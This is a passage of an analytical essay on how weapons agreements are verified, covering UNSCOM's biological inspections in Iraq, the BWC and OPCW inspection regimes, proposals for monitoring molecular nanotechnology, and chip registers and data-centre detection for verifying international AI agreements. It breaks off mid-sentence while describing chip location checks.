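The details of the purchase were as damaging to Iraq's account as the total. Hospitals buy medium in packets of up to 1 kg because it spoils quickly once opened, but these drums held 25 to 100 kg. The agency had bought types suited to growing anthrax and the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin, but not the types that hospitals use most. The health ministry kept ordering its usual small quantities, in one case only months after the agency bought 2¼ tonnes of the same media. Iraq called the purchase a one-off mistake and claimed that it had sent the missing 17 tonnes to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed all of it along with the paperwork. By this account, all of the missing medium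 had apparently gone to regions that had riots. Iraq produced documents to support its story but later had to admit that it had "recreated" them.

UNSCOM also looked at Al Hakam, a plant in the desert that Iraq said made animal feed. According to the United Nations (2005), Iraq built it in about nine months during 1988. It had costly air filters of a kind used for work with infectious agents, no foreign contractor had visited it, and Iraq had falsified the import papers for one of its fermenters.

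According to a later UNSCOM report, published in October 1995, Iraq admitted its biological weapons programme in two stages. On 1 July 1995 it admitted an offensive programme that had produced biological agents, but denied putting them into weapons. On 7 August Hussein Kamel, the general who had run much of Iraq's weapons work, left Baghdad for Jordan. Ten days later Iraq admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads. It also said that Al Hakam had produced about 6,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,425 litres of anthrax in 1990.

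The dates show that the accounting forced Iraq's first admission and Kamel's departure brought out the second, though people sometimes credit the whole discovery to Kamel. Sanctions also mattered, because they made Iraq need UNSCOM's approval badly enough to change its story. *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program*, a 1996 account, reports that the growth-medium evidence emerged in March 1995, just as at least two Security Council members were pressing to lift the trade sanctions, and persuaded them that Iraq was hiding something.

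Ordinary site monitoring contributed much less. By October 1995 UNSCOM was monitoring 79 biological sites, including 35 research and university sites and 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies. It knew of only five that had played a significant part in the weapons programme. An inspector who picked ten of the 79 at random would have had an even chance of reaching at least one of those five. The inspector would have found fermenters there, but many of the other sites had them too. Al Hakam's fermenters had come from a veterinary laboratory and a former animal-feed plant.

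The inspectors also could not determine from the accounting how much anthrax was left. In July 1995, UNSCOM suspected that Iraq had adjusted its figures for agent production to use up the missing growth medium on paper. Iraq had also destroyed weapons in 1991 without telling anyone, and the inspectors could not establish the quantities afterwards. UNSCOM concluded that it could not draw up a material balance for biological weapons because neither side of the balance had a firm basis (United Nations, 1999).

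In 2003 the American government cited unaccounted-for anthrax as part of its case for invading Iraq. After the invasion, an American-led survey found no biological weapons and judged that Iraq had probably destroyed its stocks in 1991 and 1992. The missing growth medium was strong evidence that Iraq's declaration was false, but it showed little about what Iraq still had.

### Eavesdropping through UNSCOM

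UNSCOM had little equipment of its own. Governments lent it experts and gave it aerial photographs and tips about Iraq's foreign purchases. From 1996, with help from several governments, it also listened to Iraqi security units' radio traffic to learn how they were moving hidden material. Its leaders knew about that operation and considered it part of their job.

In March 1999 the Washington Post, citing American officials, reported that US intelligence had for years used UNSCOM's remote-camera network as cover for intercepting Iraqi military communications unrelated to banned weapons. It said American technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment that relayed the cameras' pictures to Baghdad, and that UNSCOM's leadership had not known. Richard Butler, UNSCOM's chairman at the time, denied that he had let any government use it for spying.

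Butler had already withdrawn UNSCOM's inspectors from Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British aircraft attacked. The targets included security and intelligence sites that had little to do with making weapons. Iraq had long called the inspectors spies, and the reports made the charge hard to dismiss. Iraq refused to readmit them. France, Russia and China wanted a different body, and in December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees instead of officials on loan from governments. UNMOVIC's inspectors did not enter Iraq until November 2002, and the affair contributed to that gap of almost four years.

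The new staffing rules helped, but they did not end the inspectors' dependence on governments. An inspectorate with no satellites or informants needs tips from governments that have them, and those governments would like something in return. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, insisted that intelligence should flow only from governments to inspectors, but a host country cannot easily confirm that it does.

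### The protocol of 2001

While UNSCOM was working in Iraq, the convention's members were negotiating an inspection system that would cover all of them. A draft ready by spring 2001 would have created a permanent organisation and obliged each member to declare its biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and main vaccine plants, among other things. Inspectors would have visited a random selection of declared sites, with about two weeks' notice, and the host would have decided how much to show them. Separate procedures would have covered unclear declarations. If one member accused another of a violation, the organisation could also have investigated a suspicious outbreak or facility, subject to a vote by a council of member states.

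In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and any revision of it. American officials argued that visits to declared sites would not catch a government that did its weapons work elsewhere, and that a clean report would create false confidence. They also feared that visitors would learn secrets about American biodefence. The American drug industry had lobbied against random visits for years. A company's most valuable property may be a strain of microbe or the exact conditions in which it grows, and an experienced visitor can learn a lot from a plant's layout. Companies also worried that neighbours and investors would see any biological weapons inspection as an accusation.

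Supporters replied that drug factories already admit government safety inspectors, and that Britain and other countries had held practice visits without exposing the hosts' trade secrets. They hoped inspections would make cheating harder, since a government would have to declare its plants, invent a consistent explanation for each, and defend it to specialists. They did not expect a random visit to uncover a hidden weapon.

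The United States was largely right about detection. A visit on two weeks' notice, on the host's terms, would have found less at Al Hakam than UNSCOM did, and UNSCOM needed years. The American conclusion is harder to defend. Iraq's declarations were useful because they were false, and without them the inspectors would have had nothing to compare with the import records. Washington's alternative was weaker still. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) describes an American plan to investigate suspicious outbreaks and alleged attacks but not suspicious facilities, and the accused state would have kept control of the area under investigation.

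Concern about false confidence also did not explain why the talks had to end altogether. Less than two hours before a conference in December 2001 was due to close, the American delegation demanded that members end the negotiating group's mandate. The conference adjourned for almost a year. In January 2002 John Bolton, a senior State Department official, promised to "flatly oppose flawed diplomatic arrangements" of this kind. Rissanen observes that the United States was meanwhile accusing other countries of violating the convention, which strengthened the case for a neutral investigator. She also reports, citing diplomatic sources, that the United States had left some secret biodefence work out of its own annual declarations.

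### Managed access and challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the inspectorate that the biological treaty lacks. Staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely visit declared sites. Any member may also demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse.

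The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country. The OPCW's Executive Council can block the inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request, but only by a three-quarters vote of all its members. Once they arrive, the inspectors watch vehicles leaving the site while they negotiate access with the state. The state must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, and they may then stay for up to 84 hours.

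The host and the inspectors negotiate managed access. The host can cover equipment, switch off computers, and restrict chemical analysis to a yes-or-no test for listed chemicals, so that it does not reveal a company's recipe. It can also let the inspectors choose some rooms at random instead of opening all of them, or admit only one inspector to a sensitive area. If the host withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way.

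Managed access suits chemistry better than biology. Inspectors can test for a known nerve agent without analysing anything else in the sample. They could test for the genes of ordinary anthrax in the same way, but they would miss a modified organism that was not on the list. A full genetic sequence would reveal the company's strain. The timetable also gives a cheating host four and a half days, which is easily enough to sterilise its cultures and scrub the fermenters, although traces of DNA might survive.

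No member requested a challenge inspection between 1997 and at least 2025, despite many accusations. In the FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* in October 2026, Britain accused Russia of repeatedly using Novichok nerve agents and systematically using toxic chemicals in Ukraine. After the 2018 Novichok poisoning in Salisbury, Britain asked the OPCW to confirm what the poison was, but not to search a Russian laboratory. A search might have found nothing, which Russia would have presented as proof of innocence. The accuser may also have to reveal how it knew where to look, and expect a demand for an inspection in return. The power to request an inspection may still deter some violations, but nobody can measure that, and each year without a request makes the first one look more hostile.

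### The working group and the AI proposal

The convention's members returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group to propose ways of strengthening the treaty. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a proposal.

President Donald Trump appeared to offer a way forward in September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, advised governments to worry less about the details and use the political opening. But The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) reports that neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan, and that the American delegation submitted no paper to the working group in December 2025.

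It held a lunchtime event instead. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms-control official, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual declarations, flag worrying research, detect outbreaks early and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification in his last paragraph, without connecting it to AI. Some of these uses could help. For instance, software that compared trade records with declared needs might have flagged Iraq's growth medium sooner, if governments had supplied the records. But Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out that AI cannot create a verification system that the treaty's members have not agreed to.

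The Biological Weapons Convention's working group has not yet agreed on its report. When it met in August 2026, American delegates questioned whether verification arrangements should be legally binding, according to CBW Events. Iran and Russia had raised objections at earlier sessions. By the end of the week, delegates had accepted 93.5% of the draft, at least informally. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) identifies controls on exports of biological materials and technology as one of the most contested issues left. The final session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. Unless delegates approve the whole report then, no government is bound by the parts it has already accepted. If they do approve it, the draft provides for another working group to discuss possible verification measures.

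## Molecular nanotechnology: monitoring a technology that does not yet exist

Nuclear and biological inspectors look for things that people already know how to make. Proposals for monitoring molecular manufacturing date back to 1986, but nobody has yet built anything to inspect. The main concern in these proposals was self-copying, since a machine that could build almost anything could presumably build a copy of itself. Anthrax also copies itself, which made it hard to account for in Iraq.

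### Today's nanotechnology and molecular manufacturing

Today's nanotechnology consists of materials and devices with features smaller than about 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Early examples in Altmann's *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control* (2005) include improved catalysts, magnetic disk heads and cosmetics containing nanoparticles. Manufacturers make these in bulk rather than placing molecules one at a time. Some nanoparticles may harm health, but regulators can test them much as they test other chemicals.

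Molecular manufacturing would use huge numbers of tiny devices to guide reactive molecules into exact positions. Its raw materials would contain elements including carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon, according to notes of a conversation with the engineer K. Eric Drexler published by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (2015). Drexler made the idea famous in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, which described "assemblers", programmable machines smaller than a cell that could copy themselves. In the anniversary edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) calls that design needlessly complex and describes a desktop factory instead. He writes that a 10 kg factory would make 10 kg of products "in hours or less", with raw materials making up most of the cost.

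Researchers have achieved small parts of this. In 1990 two IBM scientists used the very fine needle of a microscope to spell the company's initials with 35 xenon atoms. By 2006 chemists could design DNA strands that fold and link into structures of a million atoms. In 2013 a British team made a molecular ring that moves along a thread, picks up three amino acids in order and joins them into a chain. But by 2026 nobody had publicly demonstrated a machine that builds large products in this way, or one that copies itself from simple chemicals.

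A single needle placing one atom per second would take about a billion times the age of the universe to position the 5 × 10^26 or so atoms in ten kilograms of carbon. A factory would therefore need a vast number of tools working at once. The obvious way to get them is to have the tools make more tools, so plans for molecular manufacturing usually include some form of self-copying.

### Smalley's objections

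The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued in 2001 that assemblers could never work. He said one would need many "fingers" to control all the atoms around a chemical reaction, and that fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit. He also said the fingers would be too sticky, because an atom would bond to a finger and not come off in the right place. Altmann quotes his conclusion that self-replicating mechanical nanobots "are simply not possible in our world".

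Drexler replied in an open letter, reproduced in Politech's *Drexler writes Smalley open letter on assemblers* (2003). He described assemblers as devices that position reactive molecules, and said Smalley had misrepresented his work. He pointed out that enzymes join molecules without fingers, as do ribosomes, which make proteins in cells. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and cannot make materials such as steel or crystalline silicon. Drexler said his machines would work in dry conditions and rely on mechanical guidance.

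Drexler was right that molecular assembly does not need "fingers", since ribosomes already build to a program without them. But ribosomes do not show that a dry factory could work quickly and with few enough errors. A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed his technical work in 2006 and left that question open. Drexler treats the review as a return to realism, and reports the committee's view that quantities such as speed and error rates "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence". GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* also found no consensus on whether the technology is feasible. Altmann sensibly argues that people should take the idea seriously because it does not obviously break any law of nature.

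### Sealed laboratories and limited assemblers

In a 1986 book, Drexler warned that replicators able to live outdoors might outcompete plants and bacteria, a danger he called the "gray goo problem". In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), the molecular manufacturing researchers Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle prefer the term "global ecophagy", the consumption of the biosphere. They quote Drexler's warning that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers".

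He proposed that researchers experiment only inside sealed assembler laboratories. Each would be a microscopic workspace inside a thick casing, connected to an ordinary computer. Researchers would send in instructions and receive measurements, but no physical object could leave. If sensors in the casing detected an attempt to break in, the laboratory would destroy its contents.

The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, explains in *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* why such a small container might be enough. A cubic micron (a cube a thousandth of a millimetre across) has room for millions of components. A wall one centimetre thick would be 10,000 times as wide as a one-micron device, equivalent to a wall about 18 km thick around a person.

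An inspector could count these laboratories and examine their casings, much as the IAEA checks its seals. But the casings would not stop designs from getting out. A researcher could perfect a dangerous machine in simulation and in the sealed workspace, then send the design to someone with an unsealed assembler. The scheme therefore works only if every assembler capable of building such a machine is sealed.

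Drexler proposed limited assemblers for use outside the laboratory. One kind might make only a fixed range of products, while another might stop after making a set number of copies of itself or depend on chemicals that do not occur in nature.

Drexler doubted that a worldwide ban would hold, because governments could do the research in small laboratories that outsiders would struggle to identify. He preferred that democracies develop the technology together and openly, and try to cooperate with rivals, which in 1986 meant the Soviet Union. Scientists who share a laboratory see each other's work every day, so their governments learn more than they would from occasional inspections. Open technical debate would also let outside experts check the safety designs for errors.

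This is a good argument for joint projects, but governments can verify only the projects they share. A government could send capable scientists to the joint laboratory while running a second programme at home, much as the Soviet Union hid weapons work behind Biopreparat's civilian institutes. Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects* describes a scenario in which rival powers run public and secret military programmes side by side.

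Drexler also proposed an "active shield" of defensive machines that would find and destroy dangerous replicators. *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction* (Howard, 2002) quotes the computer scientist Bill Joy's objection that the shield might malfunction and attack the biosphere. Joy wanted scientists to give up research that was too dangerous. The shield would also need to be monitored, because a rival could hardly be sure that machines spread across its territory were purely defensive.

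### Guidelines and licensed factories

Starting in 1999, the Foresight Institute turned some of these ideas into guidelines for developers. Under the guidelines, artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment, and designers should make machines depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" not found in nature, or on instructions broadcast from outside. The guidelines also recommend encrypting designs, so that a copying error scrambles the blueprint instead of producing a mutant, and keeping an audit trail of each replication.

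An audit trail would give an inspector records to check, and dependence on a supplied part would give them something physical to compare with those records. Both safeguards would help against accidents and careless companies, but the guidelines are voluntary, and somebody who wants a weapon will leave the safeguards out. *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* says that built-in safeguards could prevent accidents but do not remove the threat from a determined adversary. It also predicts that defensive systems would themselves need to replicate.

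The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) proposed tighter control. WorldChanging's *Revolution in a Box* (2006) describes CRN, founded in December 2002, as the work of two volunteers, Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix. They wanted a closely guarded international programme to develop the technology first and then distribute restricted nanofactories widely. Each factory would be large enough to see, with its molecular machinery sealed inside, and would build only designs that a central authority had approved. Users could invent new products, but only by combining approved building blocks in the design software.

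CRN's plan would let an inspector check a factory's location, its seals and the record of what it had made. It would also put one organisation in charge of what everyone could manufacture. In *Irresponsible Nanotechnology*, Treder (2006) says CRN's aims include preventing an arms race and preventing any nation, bloc or corporation from monopolising the technology. An international authority might satisfy that wording, but it would still hold a monopoly. A government that distrusted the authority would have a strong reason to build an unrestricted factory in secret.

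### Looking for waste heat

In 2000 Freitas calculated how quickly runaway replicators could consume the biosphere without anyone noticing their heat. He assumed they would release about 100 million joules for every kilogram of living matter they processed. Replicators that warmed the planet by only about 4 °C, which he took to be near the threshold for immediate detection, would need about 20 months. Faster ones would give off more heat and be detected sooner.

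A rough check supports the scale of his result. The dry mass of all living things is about 10^15 kg, so

10^15 kg × 10^8 J/kg = 10^23 J

Over twenty months, or about 5.3 × 10^7 seconds, the average output would be 1.9 × 10^15 watts, around a hundred times humanity's energy use. That is 3.7 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, about the rate at which a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide traps heat.

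But this average would give little warning. If the machines kept doubling in number, they would have consumed less than 1% of the biosphere seven doublings before they consumed all of it, and most of the warming would come too late to act on. Freitas therefore called for satellites to monitor the Earth's whole surface continuously in infrared for unexplained hot spots. He also wanted an immediate international moratorium on building nonbiological artificial organisms that could forage and reproduce, and a long-term research programme on how to stop them.

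The satellites might detect a large outbreak in a forest but would be of little use against a machine running on mains electricity indoors. Freitas's calculation covers outdoor accidents and attacks, while most of the other proposals are meant to control who has the machines.

### Altmann's limits on small machines

In 1988 the German physicist Jürgen Altmann founded a research project on using sensors to verify disarmament. His 2005 study for the German Foundation for Peace Research leaves out molecular manufacturing for lack of space and concentrates on weapons that more ordinary nanotechnology might make possible. It contains the most detailed inspection plan in this literature.

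Altmann's approach, preventive arms control, aims to stop dangerous weapons before anyone deploys them. Researchers analyse the technology and its likely military use, assess both against a set of criteria, and then work out limits and ways to verify compliance. Altmann divides the criteria into three groups. The first covers whether a weapon would undermine existing treaties, break the laws of war or help make weapons of mass destruction. The second covers stability, including whether the weapon would encourage surprise attacks, start an arms race or spread easily. The third covers peacetime dangers to people, the environment, political life and basic services such as water and electricity.

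Very small robots do badly on nearly all of these criteria. An army could hide them in an enemy's command posts before a war, ready to strike at any time. The enemy might find a few but would struggle to tell surveillance robots from armed ones, and the fear that more were in place would encourage it to attack first. Criminals could send similar machines into a house through the gap under a door.

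Altmann recommends banning almost all mobile artificial systems smaller than a limit of between 0.2 and 0.5 metres, on land, in water and in the air. The ban would apply to soldiers and civilians, start at the development stage, and include animals with electronic implants, such as remote-controlled insects. He allows narrow exceptions for exploring other planets, searching dangerous buildings, inspecting pipes and performing surgery. Separate bans would cover self-contained sensors below 3 to 5 cm, most missiles below 0.2 to 0.5 metres, and small arms that contain no metal.

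He chose size because an inspector can see it. The rule ignores whether a robot carries a weapon, how independently it acts and what its computer contains, since none of these is easy to establish from outside. The limit is far above microscopic size, so inspectors could mostly check it by eye. The crewless weapons that armies already had in 2005 were more than a metre long, so no government would have had to give any up.

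The inspectors would visit military bases, training and testing grounds, factories and research institutes. They would also need access to biological laboratories to look for altered insects, and Altmann would let them carry portable microscopes. News reports and public observation would supplement the visits. For larger robots, he proposes a ban on reusable armed uncrewed vehicles, which inspectors could verify by looking for weapons from a few metres away.

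Verifying other rules would require too much access, or would be unreliable even with it. If governments refused to ban armed robots, Altmann would require a human to make each decision to fire. Inspectors could verify this only by examining the weapon's software, which he calls "prohibitively intrusive", and the owner could easily change the software after they left. He would keep the rule anyway, because most laws of war cannot be verified in advance and courts can apply them afterwards. He advises against limiting small guidance systems, because they are hidden inside the weapons they steer.

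No state adopted the size limit. Shops now sell drones smaller than half a metre, and both armies in Ukraine have used drones of about that size to carry explosives. A ban would now mean taking these drones away from armies and millions of civilian owners. This supports Altmann's point that governments must act before deployment, but it also shows how little incentive they had to do so.

Altmann expects visual inspection to work only while robots smaller than about a millimetre remain impractical. If smaller robots become practical, he thinks states might have to accept inspections as thorough as those that workplaces and company accounts already face at home. Armed forces would resist because they depend on secrecy. He concludes that powerful small technologies may eventually push countries towards stronger international policing and less reliance on national armies, which is a very large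 political change for a verification system to require.

### Howard's inner space treaty

Sean Howard, editor of the journal *Disarmament Diplomacy*, proposed a treaty covering all nanotechnology. He called it an "inner space" treaty, after the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, and outlined two incompatible versions.

The milder version would allow nanotechnology only for peaceful purposes. Governments would report the nature, location and results of their work to the UN Secretary-General and consider requests from other members to watch experiments. All nanotechnology facilities would be open to other members' representatives, on a reciprocal basis and after reasonable notice. Howard copied this article from the rule for stations on the Moon.

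The Moon has no permanent stations, whereas Altmann counts more than 30 countries with nanotechnology activities or plans by 2001. Howard recognises this difference and suggests borrowing from the chemical weapons treaty and the failed biological weapons protocol. He asks who would separate defensive from offensive military work and how companies would protect their secrets, but answers neither question.

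The stricter version would prohibit nanotechnology altogether. A new Organisation for the Prohibition of Nanotechnology would run a global verification system and could refer violators to the UN Security Council. Members would accept challenge inspections, including at sites not already monitored, and could complain about malicious requests. The technical details would go into an annex, which Howard does not provide.

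A total ban is usually easier to verify than a limit, but the inner space treaty would ban so much that it loses this advantage. It would apply to new computer chips and cancer treatments as well as self-copying machines, and inspectors would find violations in nearly every university. Altmann dismisses the treaty in a footnote as "not very convincing". His own narrower rules are much easier to apply, although they leave out the self-copying machines that worried Howard.

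*The Arms Control Challenges of Nanotechnology* (2012), a book chapter first published as an article in *Contemporary Security Policy* in 2011, raises a more fundamental objection to both approaches, arguing that nanotechnology threatens to undermine arms control itself. Traditional arms control depends on knowing which objects are weapons and who is likely to have them. Nanotechnology combines several sciences and has many uses, so the same new material might be used in a bandage, a battery and a missile. Governments regard it as important to their economies and are reluctant to restrict it. Newcomers need relatively little infrastructure to develop it. A capability that its owner considers harmless may also look threatening to a neighbour.

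This argument is strong against a rule covering all of nanotechnology but weaker against rules on particular objects, because an inspector can measure a 10 cm robot without deciding what counts as nanotechnology. An inspector could also recognise a self-copying factory, at least if it were desktop-sized.

### One desktop factory

Suppose that somebody has built the 10 kg factory Drexler described, and that an international agency licenses every copy. Assume that a factory takes a full day to copy itself, which is slower than Drexler expects. If one copy escapes and all its descendants keep copying, then after n days there are

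2^n factories

If a single self-replicating factory and its copies doubled in number every day, there would be about a million after 20 days and a billion after 30. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of 8 kg of separated plutonium, which it calls a "significant quantity", within a month. The equivalent quantity for self-replicating factories is a single factory, so monthly inspections would be too infrequent.

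Inspectors could try to track feedstock, but the first illegal copy of the factory needs little more than 10 kg of simple chemicals. A million copies need about 10,000 tonnes, or roughly 1% of the world's daily plastic production. UNSCOM could draw conclusions from 17 missing tonnes of growth medium because few buyers had a use for so much. Tracking feedstock would work the same way only if the factory needed a chemical with few other uses. Even then, the owner might use the factory to make equipment that produced the chemical.

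Energy use is somewhat more revealing. If we take Freitas's figure of 100 million joules per kilogram as a guess for manufacturing, each copy requires about 280 kilowatt-hours. A factory that copied itself in a day would draw nearly 12 kilowatts, about ten times the average for an American home, and an electricity company might notice. Slowing the factory to one copy every ten days would cut the draw to just over one kilowatt, which would probably go unnoticed, but reaching a million factories would then take 200 days instead of 20. Monitoring electricity could therefore give inspectors more time.

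Design files are the hardest thing to count. A licensed factory could record every file it used, and inspectors could compare the record with the list of approved designs. But copying a file leaves the original in place, so inspectors would find nothing missing. The file for an unrestricted factory would be dangerous as soon as anyone had a machine that could build the factory.

Controlled parts offer more hope. The agency could make a sealed component that every factory needs and that no factory can build, perhaps because it contains a secret cryptographic key. The inspectors' balance would then be

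parts issued − parts in licensed factories − parts in store = parts unaccounted for

This would be much more accurate than a plutonium balance, because parts come in whole numbers. It would expose the theft of a part and stop a thief from copying an unmodified factory. But it would fail if somebody redesigned the factory to work without the part, which a skilled engineer with an atomically precise manufacturing machine might well manage.

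After that, the balance would still be exactly zero. Inspectors could confirm that every licensed factory was in place with its seals intact, but they would learn nothing about how many unlicensed ones existed. They might find and destroy thousands of unlicensed factories, but they could not confirm that they had found them all, and one remaining factory could replace the others within weeks.

Real growth would probably be slower than this. The owner would have to find space, power and trustworthy helpers for the new factories, and somebody might inform the authorities. A criminal might also prefer to keep one factory and stay hidden, leaving no outbreak to detect. Either way, governments could no longer rely on the agency's count to know how many factories existed.

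### Monitoring before the first copy

Several authors want monitoring to begin during development. Howard writes that the danger is not yet clear or present, and that by the time it is, "it may be too late to either eliminate or control". Nearly all the bans Altmann proposes would start at the development stage. Freitas's moratorium and CRN's international programme would also start before the first working replicator is built.

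Before that point, a developer would probably still need specialists, unusual instruments and years of failed experiments, and these leave traces that a finished factory would not. Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper, published by the Foresight Institute, adds a military reason. Countries with advanced manufacturing could have "virtual" arsenals of weapons that exist only as designs until their owners need them. Inspectors would find no stockpile to count if a country could build its missiles within days of deciding to fight. The paper recommends combining arms control and verification with collective security and limits on military capability.

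Early monitoring is difficult because nobody knows which line of research would lead to a molecular factory. GiveWell reports that molecular manufacturing gets little explicit attention in universities, but that researchers are actively working on DNA structures and scanning probe microscopes, which might contribute to it. Inspecting every such laboratory would mean visiting thousands of scientists, almost all of whom are pursuing other goals. It would also produce many false alarms, since the early steps towards a replicator may look like ordinary chemistry. A government that thinks the technology is impossible would not pay for these inspections or open its military laboratories to inspectors.

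A cheaper approach would be to agree now on a demonstration that would trigger inspections, such as a machine building one of its own working parts from supplied molecules. The agreement would cost almost nothing until somebody succeeded. But it would work only if the developer announced the result, and a military laboratory would have good reason to keep it secret.

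## Counting AI chips and finding data centres

Controlling nanofactories through a sealed part would fail once a factory could work without that part. AI chips are easier to control, because no computer can manufacture the chips it runs on. Fewer than 20 factories worldwide make the most advanced chips, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI argues that building powerful AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth.

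Most proposals for verification between states start with hardware, because a chip can only be in one place. The data and algorithms a developer also needs are as easy to copy as a nanofactory's design files. Harack and colleagues add that specialised chips far outperform other hardware at AI work, so a state that cheated could not easily do without them. They also argue that a state can learn little about the computations inside another state's data centres unless the other state cooperates. Satellites and spies can show roughly how much a country is building, but they cannot replace inspections.

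### One training run in chips and megawatts

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs of 10^26 FLOP or more, and a chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second. The smallest forbidden run then needs

10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

That is about 32,000 chips running for 90 days. If each draws 1.4 kW, including its share of the server and the cooling, the cluster needs about 45 MW. A building of that size is hard to hide, and so is the purchase of 32,000 chips.

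Monitoring chips and data centres gets harder as developers keep finding ways to get the same results from less computing. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient every year. At that rate, after two years a developer could reach the same capability with a ninth of the computing, or about 3,600 chips and 5 MW.

Newer chips reduce the numbers further. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, rates its B200 at about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second for 16-bit arithmetic, a format common in training. The table assumes that the B200 achieves 40% of that speed in practice and draws 2 kW, including its share of the power for the server and cooling.

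| Chip | When | Chips needed for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second | Now | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| The same chip | In two years | 3,600 | 5 MW |
| B200 | Now | 14,300 | 29 MW |
| B200 | In two years | 1,600 | 3 MW |

Nvidia already sells a faster generation, called Vera Rubin, so even the B200 figures are on the high side.

### From the factory to the register

A chip register would list every advanced chip, its owner and its location. Data centre operators would enter the chips they own and update the register whenever they sold or moved any. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set one up within a year. For new chips, the register could start at the factory, and inspectors could then compare the totals:

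chips made − chips at declared sites − chips scrapped = chips unaccounted for

UNSCOM made much the same comparison with Iraq's growth medium, and chips are easier to count. Chip factories depend on a few suppliers of specialised machines, such as the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and Thiergart think tracking these machines could prevent secret chip production for years.

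The United States has begun to regulate this part of the supply chain, mainly to keep advanced chips from China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Factories and assembly companies anywhere in the world now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the American government has approved or authorised the chip's designer. The rule also requires a licence to send such chips to data centres that rent more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. It gives companies a legal reason to know who designed their chips and who will use them, though it does not create a register.

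### Counting chips on site

Inspectors would visit each declared site, pick chips at random from the register and check that they were there. Suppose a site declares 32,000 chips and somebody has removed 3,600, enough for the smaller run in the example. An inspector who checks 26 chips has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If the 3,600 came from a national stock of a million chips spread over many sites, inspectors would need about 830 checks for the same chance, which is still not many for an agency with a proper budget.

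An operator could still move chips after inspectors had counted them, so Scher and Thiergart propose cameras, tamper-evident seals and controls on what leaves the building, like those the IAEA uses for plutonium. They would also like owners to house their chips in fewer, larger data centres, which they would use remotely while still owning the chips. This would leave fewer sites to monitor, but whoever controlled those sites would have power over everyone whose chips were inside. They advise against putting AI data centres on military bases, where governments would be least willing to admit foreign inspectors.

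A list of a country's most valuable data centres would also help an enemy plan air strikes, and Iran complains of the same danger in its nuclear declarations. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But each could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. A smaller country with one large data centre and no such deterrent has more reason to hesitate before disclosing its location.

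### Searching for undeclared sites

Satellites can detect construction, power lines and cooling equipment, and grid records may reveal unexplained electricity use. Scher and Thiergart think these methods might be effective for finding sites with more than 50,000 AI chips, but they don't recommend relying on them for smaller ones. A cluster of 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They cite an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 10 MW, and another that more than 80% of data centre power was used for work other than AI. An analyst looking for a 5 MW cluster would therefore have to rule out many data centres that do other work.

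For this reason Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips from the factory. Baker and colleagues also treat satellite images only as a supplement. Images cannot show what the machines inside a data centre produce, just as they cannot for North Korea's new enrichment building.

People who work at a secret site know much more about it than outside observers do, and whistleblower programmes and staff interviews can draw on that knowledge without new technology. Baker and colleagues are unsure how well these methods would work, since that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A large cluster needs builders, electricians, engineers and accountants, but a cluster a ninth of the size probably needs fewer of them.

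In 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would pay informants between 10% and 30% of the fines collected from chip smugglers, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill would also require the Commerce Department to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. It then went to the House of Representatives for approval. Such a reward could work well against a smuggling company. It would do less to persuade an engineer in a secret government data centre to come forward, because the engineer would risk prison and the government would pay no fines to fund a reward.

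Intelligence agencies can search without the other state's permission, but their findings are hard for anyone else to check. The UNSCOM affair also showed how much close ties to such agencies can damage an inspectorate.

### Chip location checks

A chip could also help to establish its own location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the most popular method. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a reply signed with a secret key stored inside it. The signature identifies the chip. The server times the reply, and the time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

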